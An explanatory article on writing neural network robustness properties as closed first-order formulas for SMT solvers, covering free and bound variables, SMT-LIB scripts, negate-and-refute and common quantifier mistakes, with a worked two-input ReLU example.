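# Neural network robustness as a closed formula: what an SMT solver needs before it can decide a safety property

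## Formulas, structures and classifiers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by computer, that a trained neural network behaves in some stated way on every input in a given set. Such a proof covers the whole set, even if it is infinite, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The property researchers have studied most is robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains that the field works with partial properties like this because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, or therefore prove that a network does it correctly. But we can state mathematically that the answer should stay the same when the picture gets slightly brighter.

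One way to prove a safety property of a neural network is to write the property as a formula of first-order logic and give it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and other data can be true. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that small changes to certain inputs leave the system's advice unchanged. The value of such a proof depends on which variables the formula quantifies and what its symbols mean, so this section explains the logic first.

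### Terms, formulas and free variables

First-order logic is a formal language for making statements about objects, which here are mostly numbers. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (if … then) and the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists) always have the same meaning. The meanings of constant symbols such as 2, function symbols such as +, and relation symbols such as > depend on the subject. The language also has variables, such as x, y and z.

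A term is an expression that stands for an object. Variables and constants are terms, and so is a function symbol applied to terms. A formula is an expression that can be true or false. The simplest formulas apply a relation symbol to terms, and larger ones are built from these with connectives and quantifiers. For example, x + 2 > y is a formula, and x, y, 2 and x + 2 are the terms in it.

The formula x + 2 > y is neither true nor false on its own, because x and y are free variables and nothing fixes their values. In ∃y (x + 2 > y), y is a bound variable, and the part in parentheses is the scope of the quantifier. The variable x is still free, so the formula still has no truth value of its own. Adding a second quantifier gives ∀x ∃y (x + 2 > y), which has no free variables. Such a formula is called a sentence, or closed formula.

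The name of a bound variable is arbitrary. The formula ∃z (x + 2 > z) means the same as ∃y (x + 2 > y), whereas replacing the free x with another letter gives a formula about a different variable. The same letter can be both free and bound in one formula. In (x > 5) ∧ ∃x (x + 2 > y), the x in x > 5 is free, and the x in x + 2 > y is bound and unrelated to the first. Strictly, then, the terms "free" and "bound" apply to each occurrence of a variable.

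### Truth in a structure

Even a sentence has no truth value until a structure gives its symbols meanings. A structure has a domain, a non-empty set of objects that the quantifiers range over. It assigns an object in the domain to each constant symbol, a function on the domain to each function symbol and a relation on the domain to each relation symbol. The real numbers and the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, each with ordinary addition and ordering, are structures for the vocabulary above. A valuation assigns an object in the domain to each variable.

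Given a structure and a valuation, we evaluate a formula by computing its terms, then checking the relations between them, then applying the connectives. For example, over the reals, the formula x + 2 > y is true when x = 1 and y = 2, because x + 2 is 3 and 3 > 2. If y is 3 instead, the formula is false. The formula ∃y φ is true under a valuation if some object makes φ true when assigned to y, with all other values unchanged, and ∀y φ is true if every object does.

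The initial valuation doesn't affect whether a sentence is true, because the quantifiers replace the value of every variable in it, but the choice of structure can. For example, ∃y ∀x (x + 2 > y) means that a single y is less than x + 2 for every x. This is true over the natural numbers, because x + 2 is always at least 2, so y = 1 works. It is false over the reals, because for any y, choosing x = y − 2 makes x + 2 equal to y. If the quantifiers are swapped to give ∀x ∃y (x + 2 > y), the sentence is true in both structures, because y can now depend on x, and y = x works.

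A background theory is a class of permitted structures. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), the reference document for SMT solvers, defines a theory directly as such a class, often with only one member, because no list of first-order axioms singles out the real numbers. Logic textbooks often define a theory by a list of axioms instead. A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in some permitted structure and valid if it is true in all of them. A model of a sentence is a structure in which the sentence is true. If the permitted structures are the naturals and the reals, then ∃y ∀x (x + 2 > y) is satisfiable but not valid. If only the reals are permitted, it is unsatisfiable.

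In any structure, a sentence φ is either true or false, and its negation ¬φ has the opposite value. So φ is valid (true in every permitted structure) exactly when ¬φ is unsatisfiable (true in none). A program that can only search for models can therefore prove that φ is valid by ruling out every model of ¬φ.

### What an SMT solver takes in and gives back

Satisfiability modulo theories is the problem of deciding whether a sentence is satisfiable when a background theory constrains the meaning of its symbols. Such theories cover real numbers, integers, floating-point numbers, fixed-length strings of bits, arrays and more. SMT-LIB, the research initiative that maintains the solvers' common language, notes that methods specialised for one theory and a restricted class of formulas can outperform general-purpose theorem provers in practice. For neural networks the usual choice is linear real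 arithmetic. Its variables range over the real numbers, and its formulas can add variables and multiply them by constants, but cannot multiply variables together.

A user of a solver names the theory, declares any further constants whose values the theory leaves open, asserts one or more sentences (SMT-LIB does not allow formulas with free variables) and asks the solver to check them. Barrett and colleagues define three possible answers. *Sat* means that the solver has found a model of the theory in which all the assertions are true, and the user can then ask for the values it gives to the declared constants. *Unsat* means that the solver has established that no such model exists. *Unknown* means that the search was inconclusive, perhaps because time or memory ran out or because the solver's method is incomplete for those formulas, so when the assertion is a negated property, the property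 remains undecided.

Albarghouthi illustrates the procedure with a toy property, that x + 1 ≤ 1 whenever x ≤ 0.1. Written as a formula, this is ∀x (x ≤ 0.1 ⇒ x + 1 ≤ 1). An implication fails only when its first part holds and its second does not, so the negation is ∃x (x ≤ 0.1 ∧ x + 1 > 1). The negation is satisfiable because x = 0.1 gives x + 1 = 1.1, and this counterexample shows that the property is false. If the bound is lowered from 0.1 to 0, the negation is true only if some x is both at most 0 and greater than 0. No such number exists, so the answer is *unsat*, and the corrected property is proved for infinitely many values of x without testing any of them.

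### Networks that classify

The procedure is the same when a neural network takes the place of "x + 1", but the formula is much longer. For this purpose, a network is a function that turns one list of real numbers into another. It consists of nodes arranged in layers. The input layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each node in the next layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results and another number called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The last layer holds the output, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then fixed, so they appear as numbers in a formula about the network.

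Most of what follows uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If V is the column of values in one layer, W the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, and B the column of biases in that next layer, then the next layer's values are ReLU(WV + B), with ReLU applied to each entry separately. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

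Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. ReLU prevents this and can still be expressed in linear arithmetic, since y = max(0, z) holds exactly when (z > 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0). Functions like ReLU, which follow one linear rule in each of finitely many regions, are called piecewise linear. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is also piecewise linear.

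Katz and colleagues use a very small network as a running example. It has one input x, two hidden ReLU nodes, one output and no biases, and its output always equals its input. For example, weights of 1 and −1 into the hidden nodes and 1 and −1 out of them give the output max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For x = 3, the hidden values are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2, they are 0 and 2, and the output is −2. To prove that the output equals the input for every x, it is enough to check x > 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, because the network is linear in each case.

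A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. It has one output per class, called that class's score, and its answer is the class with the highest score. With two classes, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 mean class 1. Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change which class wins, and a formula about the class can leave it out.

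The highest-score rule does not determine a class when two scores tie for highest. Albarghouthi assumes that there are no ties, which is convenient but cannot be true at every point of the input space. The scores of a ReLU network vary continuously with the input, so if a two-class network puts one picture in class 1 and another in class 2, the scores must be equal somewhere on the straight line between them. A property written in logic therefore has to specify how to treat ties. Some systems use the lowest score instead. In the aircraft system that Katz and colleagues verified, the network scores the possible manoeuvres and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

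### Small changes and adversarial examples

Robustness concerns small changes to an input, so defining it requires a measure of their size, commonly the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest absolute difference in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same changes in opposite order. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from the original and an ℓ2 distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. Changing only one pixel, by 0.5, makes both distances 0.5. The single-pixel change is therefore larger than the uniform shift in ℓ∞ distance but much smaller in ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ limit is also easier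 to write as a formula. A limit of 0.1 means that each pixel stays within 0.1 of its original value, which takes only linear inequalities, whereas an ℓ2 limit requires squares.

Small changes matter because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and constructed them, with changes that are hard to see, for every sample and every network they studied. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered no pixel by more than 1.6% of the brightness range, and in 38% of their image trials a current vision-language model then named an object that was not in the picture, confirmed that it was there and denied the presence of the real one.

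Faulty training does not seem to be the whole cause either. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights, before any training. They proved that, with high probability, changing a typical input with d coordinates by around 1/√d of its ℓ2 norm is enough to flip the network's answer. For d = 784, that factor is 1/28. Their proof covers smooth variants of ReLU, and they conjecture the same for ReLU itself.

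Random testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%, while far smaller adversarial changes reduced it to zero. Exhaustive testing is infeasible because, if each of 784 pixels may go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, a single image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with 375 digits. Ruling out adversarial examples around an image therefore requires reasoning about all the variants together.

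The property to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, for a chosen distance ε, if it assigns the same class to every input within ε of that input. The definition covers one input at a time, so a network can be locally robust at one photograph and not at another. It also requires only that the class stay the same, so a network that labels a photograph of a panda "cat", along with every image within ε of it, is locally robust at that photograph.

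## Why solvers are given sentences

The definition of local robustness applies to "every input", a condition that is easy to lose when writing it as a formula. For a fixed input c and distance ε, consider the formula "if x is within ε of c, then the network gives x and c the same class". Here x is a free variable, so the formula is not yet true or false. Putting ∀x in front gives local robustness at c, whereas putting ∃x in front makes the formula trivially true for every network, because x = c satisfies it. The rules for SMT solvers require the user to choose one of these quantifiers before the solver starts, although the user may do so without noticing.

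### What a truth value depends on

A sentence needs only a structure A to have a truth value, but an open formula, which has at least one free variable, generally also needs a valuation v. This matters most for negation, because ruling out the negation of a sentence establishes the sentence, but the same reasoning fails for open formulas. For example, x > 3 and its negation, x ≤ 3, are each true for some real x but not all, so we can't infer from the fact that x ≤ 3 can be true whether x > 3 can be.

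### Constraint 3

Constraint 3 of the SMT-LIB standard limits scripts, the sequences of commands that users send to solvers, to closed formulas. A binder such as `forall` or `exists` must introduce each variable in a script, and a quantifier also states the variable's sort, or type (`Real`, `Int` and so on).

Barrett and colleagues say the requirement that formulas be closed is mostly technical and made for convenience. A closed formula already contains the sort of each variable, but if free variables were allowed, a script would have to record their sorts separately. The solver's answer can depend on these sorts. For example, 3 < x ∧ x < 4 is satisfiable if x is a real number and unsatisfiable if x is an integer.

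They also argue that the constraint costs nothing as far as satisfiability is concerned. An open formula is satisfiable if some structure and some valuation together make it true. For x + 2 > 5, one way to ask this with a sentence is to put ∃x in front:

```
(set-logic LRA)
(assert (exists ((x Real)) (> (+ x 2.0) 5.0)))
(check-sat)        ; sat
```

LRA stands for linear real arithmetic, and operators come before their arguments, so `(+ x 2.0)` is x + 2. The other way is to replace the variable with a fresh constant symbol, one that the script uses for nothing else:

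```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(assert (> (+ x 2.0) 5.0))
(check-sat)        ; sat
(get-value (x))    ; for example ((x 4.0))
```

The prefix QF means "quantifier-free". If a pair (A, v) makes the open formula true, then the object v assigns to x makes the ∃x sentence true and can also serve as the meaning of the new constant. Conversely, any value the solver finds for the constant can serve as the value of the variable. This works only if the theory places no restriction of its own on the constant. The standard guarantees this by requiring that a model of a theory remain a model when only the meanings of the free symbols change.

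In the second script, `get-value` returns a number greater than 3. The same command would cause an error in the first script because x does not exist outside its quantifier. Users who want to see a counterexample therefore declare constants.

Declared constants and quantified variables also behave differently when a script has several assertions, which the solver checks jointly. A declared x is the same number throughout, so the solver returns *unsat* if the user asserts x > 3 and then x < 2. If the user closes each assertion separately, as ∃x (x > 3) and ∃x (x < 2), the solver returns *sat*, because x can be 4 in the first and 1 in the second. To preserve the meaning, the user has to close the whole conjunction with one quantifier, as ∃x (x > 3 ∧ x < 2).

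If the script neither binds nor declares x, the assertion is an error:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(assert (> (+ x 2.0) 5.0))    ; error: unknown symbol x
(check-sat)
```

The solver has to check each assertion against the current signature, the collection of symbols that the logic and the script have introduced so far. Here x is not in the signature, so the solver prints an error message. It may then exit or continue as if the faulty command had not been there. If it continues, it will answer *sat*, because no assertions remain and every structure satisfies an empty list of them. Losing an assertion can only add models, so it can lead to a spurious counterexample, but it cannot make a satisfiable query unsatisfiable and so produce a false proof.

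Satisfiability is also defined for open formulas, so it is slightly too strong to say that a solver must be given a sentence. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo define an open formula as satisfiable when its existential closure is. Solvers also accept `(> (+ x 2.0) 5.0)` once the script declares x. Formally this is a sentence, because x is now a constant symbol, but it looks exactly like an open formula, and people often call such constants "variables". *Arithmetic*, a page in Microsoft's guide to its solver Z3, explains that `check-sat` makes Z3 look for an interpretation of the declared constants that makes all the formulas true, so the user gets the existential reading without writing a quantifier.

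### Existential and universal closure

The existential reading is right for a user who wants to know whether some x satisfies the formula, but robustness is a claim about all x. The table below gives the truth values of the existential and universal closures of three formulas over the reals. It also gives a solver's answers when x is a declared constant and the user asserts either the formula φ or its negation.

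| φ | ∃x φ | ∀x φ | Answer to φ | Answer to ¬φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + 1 > x | true | true | *sat* | *unsat* |
| x > 3 | true | false | *sat* | *sat* |
| x + 1 < x | false | false | *unsat* | *sat* |

(The fourth combination, with ∃x φ false and ∀x φ true, is impossible because every domain contains at least one object.)

The answer to φ always agrees with ∃x φ, so it cannot distinguish the first row from the second. The answer to ¬φ can distinguish them, because it is *unsat* exactly when ∀x φ is true. If ∀x φ is false, some x makes φ false, which is what ∃x ¬φ states.

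To prove a "for all" property, we negate it, which turns the outer ∀x into ∃x, and then replace x with a declared constant. If the answer is *sat*, the constant's value is a counterexample. This method is called negate-and-refute.

If we forget to negate a property and take *sat* to mean that it holds, we can accept a false property. Albarghouthi's toy property, that x + 1 ≤ 1 whenever x ≤ 0.1, is false, but if we declare x and assert the implication as it stands, the solver returns *sat*. The satisfying value might be x = 0, for which both parts of the implication hold, or x = 5, which makes the implication true only because 5 is greater than 0.1.

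We could instead assert ∀x φ, since LRA allows quantifiers. With no other declared symbols, *sat* would then mean that the property is true and *unsat* that it is false. But *unsat* would come without a counterexample, and solving would tend to be slower. Barrett and colleagues note that satisfiability over the reals is decidable even with quantifiers, but that restricting the input to quantifier-free formulas, and then to linear ones, allows increasingly fast solvers. Quantifiers matter even more in the theory of arrays, where satisfiability is decidable for quantifier-free formulas but not in general.

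Negate-and-refute requires only that the solver's input language can express the negation of the property. Conjunctions of linear inequalities alone are not enough, because the negation of x > 3 ∧ y > 3 is the disjunction x ≤ 3 ∨ y ≤ 3. Quantifier-free linear arithmetic can express such negations because it allows any combination of connectives.

Implicit quantification can also be universal. Version 2.7 of SMT-LIB lets users declare sort parameters, which stand for arbitrary sorts, and an assertion that contains one applies to every sort available in the script. Barrett and colleagues warn that asserting the negation of such a formula does not negate the universal claim. Suppose a user tries to prove the false claim that every sort has at most two elements, in a script whose sorts include Bool, which has two elements, and Int, which has infinitely many. The user declares a sort parameter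 A and asserts the apparent negation, "A has more than two elements". Under the standard's rule, this means that *every* sort has more than two elements. Bool does not, so the answer is *unsat*, and the false claim appears proved.

The remedy is to declare a single new sort in place of A, just as a fresh constant replaces a variable. Robustness queries don't need sort parameters, but the example shows that proving a property by refuting its negation is sound only if the negation covers the quantifiers the user did not write.

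### Leaving a variable free on purpose

Sometimes an open formula is what we want. Take a classifier with one input x that answers "high" if x > 1 and "low" otherwise. It is locally robust at the input 3, for distance e, if

∀x ((3 − e ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3 + e) ⇒ x > 1).

With a number in place of e, this is a sentence. With e free, it describes all the distances for which the classifier is robust at 3. Quantifier elimination is a procedure that turns such a formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. Here the implication fails for some x exactly when the interval from 3 − e to 3 + e contains a number that is at most 1, which happens when e ≥ 2. The result is therefore e < 2, a condition on the free variable and not a yes or no. (If every variable is bound, elimination leaves only a statement about numbers, such as 0 < 2, so it can also serve as a decision method.)

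Closing the formula over e would give much less information. The universal closure is false, because e = 2 is a counterexample. The existential closure is true, but the solver might return e = 0 or e = −1 as its witness. When e = −1, the interval is empty, so the implication holds only because there is no x to test.

### Theory symbols and free symbols

The truth of a closed formula no longer depends on the valuation, but it still depends on the structure. Which structures are allowed depends first on the theory. *Reals_Ints* (Tinelli, 2010), SMT-LIB's declaration of the combined theory of real and integer numbers, requires the sort Real to be the set of all real numbers, each decimal to denote the corresponding real number, and addition and ordering to have their ordinary meanings. If we leave division aside for now, these requirements determine a single structure, so any sentence that uses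 only these theory symbols is either true or false. For such sentences, "satisfiable", "valid" and "true" mean the same thing.

The theory of arrays has many models. SMT-LIB defines it with axioms about reading and writing array entries, and any structure that satisfies these axioms is a model. A sentence about arrays can therefore be satisfiable without being valid.

Even over the reals, a sentence can be satisfiable without being valid if it contains a declared constant. In its catalogue of logics, SMT-LIB describes LRA as consisting of closed formulas that may contain "free constant symbols". Unlike a free variable, which gets its value from the valuation, a free symbol is a constant or function symbol that the script declares and the theory leaves open, so its meaning comes from the structure. If we declare a real constant c, there is one permitted structure for every real value of c.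 The formula c > 3 is then a sentence, so it has a truth value in each structure, but it is true in some and false in others, which makes it satisfiable but not valid.

A free symbol can also be a function. In fact, `declare-const` is shorthand for declaring a function with no arguments. When a function has arguments, the solver may choose its value at every point, which goes beyond what a quantifier over numbers can express. This creates another way to ask the wrong question:

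```
(set-logic QF_UFLRA)
(declare-fun N (Real) Real)
(assert (not (= (N 1.0) 1.0)))
(check-sat)        ; sat
```

The letters UF in the name of the logic allow such functions. Suppose that N is supposed to be ReLU, for which N(1) = 1. The script never states this, so the solver is free to use some other function, such as one that is 0 everywhere, and the "counterexample" has nothing to do with ReLU. Replacing the `declare-fun` line with a definition fixes the problem:

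```
(define-fun N ((x Real)) Real (ite (> x 0.0) x 0.0))
```

`ite` means "if, then, else". The definition has the same effect as declaring N and asserting that N(x) equals the expression on the right for every x. The solver now correctly returns *unsat*.

Division is a theory symbol, but the theory does not fix its value when the divisor is 0. Microsoft explains that Z3 gives division by zero an unspecified value. SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, describes the general rule that a solver may choose values for the undefined cases, and that a problem is satisfiable if some choice makes it so. So 1/0 = 7 and 1/0 = 8 are each satisfiable, but not together. For an experimental track in 2026, the competition proposes that solvers report the values they chose. Without them, nobody could check a model that relies on 1/0 being 7.

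Division by zero acts as a free function in SMT-LIB, and Jovanović (2026) proved that this makes its nonlinear real arithmetic undecidable, meaning that no program can give the correct answer for every formula. The proof relies on using this function to encode problems about integers in formulas about real numbers. Linear real arithmetic is unaffected because SMT-LIB allows division there only in fractions with a fixed, non-zero denominator.

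### The fixed-interpretation assumption

People verify networks to learn about a running system, and applying the solver's answer to that system requires a further assumption. Let φ be a sentence about a network and A the structure in which the solver evaluates it. The fixed-interpretation assumption is that every theory symbol in φ has one meaning, set in advance and shared by the solver and the running system. The bound variables must range over the values the system works with. A constant such as 0.1 must stand for the number the system uses, and + and ≤ must stand for the operations it performs. Free symbols are exempt because the query deliberately leaves their meaning open. If the assumption holds, φ is true in A exactly when the corresponding statement about the system is true.

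Division by zero violates the first half of the assumption, since the theory sets no value in advance. Rounding violates the second half. For example, a solver can correctly prove ∀x (x + 1 > x) over the reals, as in the first row of the table. But the corresponding statement is false in double precision, the common 64-bit format for floating-point numbers, where adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again because neighbouring numbers of that size are 2 apart.

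The text of a formula does not reveal such a mismatch. Barrett and colleagues point out that even numerals have no built-in meaning in SMT-LIB, and that a decimal may denote a rational number in one theory and a floating-point value in another. Because the standard fixes the theories, two solvers given the same script decide the same problem. That problem describes the deployed network only if the user's chosen theory matches the system's software and hardware, which the solver cannot check.

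## Local robustness written out and tested on a small network

Let x₀ be an input to which a network N gives class c. The network is locally robust at x₀, for distance ε, if

∀x (‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ N gives x the class c),

where ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the ℓ∞ distance between x and x₀. The quantifier binds x, the changed input. Every other symbol needs a definite value before the formula is a sentence: the reference input x₀, the radius ε, the class c, and the weights and biases inside N. To find c, we run the network once on x₀. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses problems of this kind. As an example of a single problem, Kaulen and colleagues (2025), in *VNN-COMP 2025 Report*, give an MNIST classifier together with one input image, a value of ε and a time limit.

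Papers use different letters for the reference input and the changed input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses x for the reference input and x₀ for the changed one, so a reader has to check the quantifier to tell them apart.

### A network with two inputs

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden nodes and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − 2·h₂.

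Its answer is class A if s is positive and class B otherwise. (We can think of h₁ as the score of class A and 2·h₂ as the score of class B. Then s is the margin by which A leads, and a tie goes to B.) The reference input is x₀ = (1, 1), where h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and s = 2, so its class is A. For ε = 0.4, local robustness at x₀ is the sentence

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ((|x₁ − 1| ≤ 0.4 ∧ |x₂ − 1| ≤ 0.4) ⇒ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) > 0).

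This network is small enough to check by hand. The inputs within ε of (1, 1) form a square with sides of length 2ε. If ε is at most 1, then x₁ + x₂ is never negative in the square, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2 − 2ε. Where x₁ > x₂, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁. This is smallest at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε), where x₂ is as small as possible and x₁ as large as possible. The score there is 2 − 4ε, the lowest in the whole square.

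At ε = 0.4 the least score is 0.4, so every input in the square has class A and the sentence is true. At ε = 0.6 the corner (1.6, 0.4) has score −0.4, so the sentence is false. The sentence first becomes false at ε = 1/2, where the corner (1.5, 0.5) has score 0 and therefore class B. The network is locally robust at (1, 1) for 0 ≤ ε < 1/2.

The threshold depends on which inputs the formula allows. If x₁ and x₂ were pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, we would add 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 to the left side of the implication. The worst allowed input at ε = 0.6 would then be (1, 0.4), which scores 0.2, so the sentence would be true, and the threshold would rise to 2/3.

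### The negated query

For negate-and-refute, we ask for an x that is within 0.4 of x₀ and does not have class A, which in this network means s ≤ 0. With declared constants for the variables, the script is:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(define-fun eps () Real 0.4)
(declare-const x1 Real)                  ; the changed input
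(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)                  ; the hidden nodes
(declare-const h2 Real)
(assert (= h1 (relu (+ x1 x2))))
(assert (= h2 (relu (- x1 x2))))
(assert (and (<= (- x1 1.0) eps) (<= (- 1.0 x1) eps)))
(assert (and (<= (- x2 1.0) eps) (<= (- 1.0 x2) eps)))
(assert (<= (- h1 (* 2.0 h2)) 0.0))      ; not class A
(check-sat)                              ; unsat
```

Linear real arithmetic has no built-in absolute value, so each distance limit takes two inequalities. The answer *unsat* means that no input within 0.4 of (1, 1) gets class B, which proves the property.

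If we change 0.4 to 0.6, the solver returns *sat*, and `(get-value (x1 x2 h1 h2))` might return 1.6, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.2. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on (1.6, 0.4). The solver may return a different one, because the counterexamples fill a triangle with corners (1.6, 0.4), (1.2, 0.4) and (1.6, 0.533…). At (1.2, 0.4) the score is exactly 0. The triangle takes up 1/54 of the square, so a few dozen random test points could easily miss it, even with only two inputs.

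The script also declares h₁ and h₂, which do not appear as variables in the original sentence. Albarghouthi writes such properties in the form (precondition ∧ network) ⇒ postcondition. Here the precondition is the distance limit, the network part is the equations for the hidden nodes, and the postcondition is s > 0. Negating the implication negates only the postcondition. The equations for h₁ and h₂ stay as they are, because a counterexample must be something the network computes. If we left out the equation for h₂, the solver could set h₂ to 1,000 and report a violation at (1, 1) itself.

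In this form, the property quantifies h₁ and h₂ universally and the query quantifies them existentially, as they do x₁ and x₂. This causes no trouble because each input determines exactly one value for each hidden node. Linear arithmetic cannot express the curve of an activation function such as the sigmoid, so Albarghouthi instead gives the solver a range of permitted outputs for each range of inputs. An *unsat* result still proves the property, but a counterexample may use an output that the real function never produces for that input.

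### More than two classes, and ties

With more than two classes, the postcondition is a conjunction with one inequality for each rival of c, so its negation is a disjunction. If Nⱼ(x) is the score of class j, the classes are 1, 2 and 3, and c = 1, the negated property is

∃x (‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ∧ (N₂(x) ≥ N₁(x) ∨ N₃(x) ≥ N₁(x))).

For ten digits there are nine rivals, and the property is false if any of them can match or exceed c's score. SMT solvers accept this disjunction directly, but many tools built specially for neural networks do not. Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, can generate queries for such tools automatically, and its manual page *Verifying a specification* explains that one property often has to become many queries. Here we can write one query for each rival. The property is true if all nine are *unsat* and false if any of them yields a counterexample.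 The split is valid because "some x satisfies A or B" means the same as "some x satisfies A, or some x satisfies B".

The formula above counts a tie as a violation, but published definitions differ. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) prints a Vehicle program for MNIST that requires the correct digit to score strictly higher than every other. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) require only that no other score be higher, so a tie counts as keeping the class. On the small network, the two definitions give different results only at radius ε = 1/2, where the strict version of the formula is false and the other is true.

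Running code also has a rule for ties, such as NumPy's `argmax` returning the first of the tied classes. A postcondition that matches this rule exactly requires c to score strictly more than every class before it and at least as much as every class after it. This holds whenever c scores strictly more than all other classes, so a user who doesn't know the tie rule can prove that stricter condition instead. At worst, the solver then returns a tie that the software would have resolved in favour of c.

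### Three closure errors

Every formula in the script is closed, but a formula closed in the wrong way expresses a different property. The small network illustrates three such mistakes, and because we know the threshold is 1/2, we can tell when an answer is misleading.

Suppose first that we forget to negate the property, as with Albarghouthi's toy property. We keep x₁ and x₂ as declared constants, set ε to 0.6 and assert that if x is within 0.6 of (1, 1), then s > 0. The solver returns *sat* because x = (1, 1) satisfies the assertion, although the network is not robust at 0.6. Asserting the distance limit and s > 0 separately does not help, since (1, 1) satisfies both. Either query is satisfiable for every network that gives class A to x₀ and every ε ≥ 0.

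The next error is to negate the property correctly but leave ε unconstrained, by replacing the line that defines `eps` with `(declare-const eps Real)`. The solver again returns *sat*, perhaps with ε = 0.6 and x = (1.6, 0.4). Any network that gives another class somewhere will produce *sat*, because the solver can choose an ε large enough to reach that input, so the result doesn't show whether the network is robust at 0.4. Adding `(assert (= eps 0.4))` fixes the query. So does `(assert (<= eps 0.4))`, because every counterexample at a smaller radius is also a counterexample at 0.4.

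The third error is easy to make when writing one script for many reference inputs. We declare constants a₁ and a₂ for the reference input, include a second copy of the network to compute its class, and assert that x and a are within 0.4 of each other but have different classes. If we then forget to assert a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, the solver may return a = (1.5, 0.6) and x = (1.5, 0.4). These points are 0.2 apart, and their scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so their classes differ. But the reference input we meant to test is (1, 1), where the network is robust at 0.4.

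With x₀ free, the question becomes global, namely whether any two inputs within ε of each other have different classes. For this network the answer is yes for every positive ε, because we can choose one point on each side of the boundary x₁ = 3x₂, as close together as we like. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, remarks that global same-class robustness hardly ever holds.

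*Position* (2025), an article on the limits of certified robustness, gives the local guarantee without quantifiers, as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′). The surrounding text makes clear that the property is local, so x is the given input and ∀ applies only to x′. A reader who put ∀ in front of both variables would mistakenly state the global property.

Leaving ε or x₀ free can make a robust network look fragile. An *unsat* result would still prove local robustness at (1, 1), since the solver would have ruled out counterexamples for all radii or all reference inputs, including the ones we care about. Forgetting to negate the robustness property is more dangerous because it can make a fragile network look robust.

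As in the earlier one-input example, a free ε is useful if x stays universally quantified. Eliminating x₁ and x₂ from

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ((|x₁ − 1| ≤ ε ∧ |x₂ − 1| ≤ ε) ⇒ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) > 0)

gives ε < 1/2, which settles every radius at once. Negative values of ε again satisfy the condition vacuously, so the meaningful radii are those with 0 ≤ ε < 1/2.

### Other definitions of robustness

So far robustness has meant keeping the same class, but researchers also use the word for other properties. Cordeiro and colleagues define a robust network as one whose output changes by at most some small δ, even though the Vehicle program in the same article is about keeping the class. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compare four definitions, each of which sets a condition on all x within ε of x₀:

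- Classification robustness: x has the class c.
- Standard robustness: the output at x differs from the output at x₀ by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output at x differs from the output at x₀ by at most L times the distance between x and x₀.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of class c at x is at least some threshold η.

For the small network at (1, 1) with output s, we can work out when the first three hold. Within distance ε, s changes by at most 4ε, and the change is largest at the same corner as before.

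| Definition | Holds at (1, 1), for ε > 0, when |
| --- | --- |
| Classification | ε < 1/2 |
| Standard | δ ≥ 4ε |
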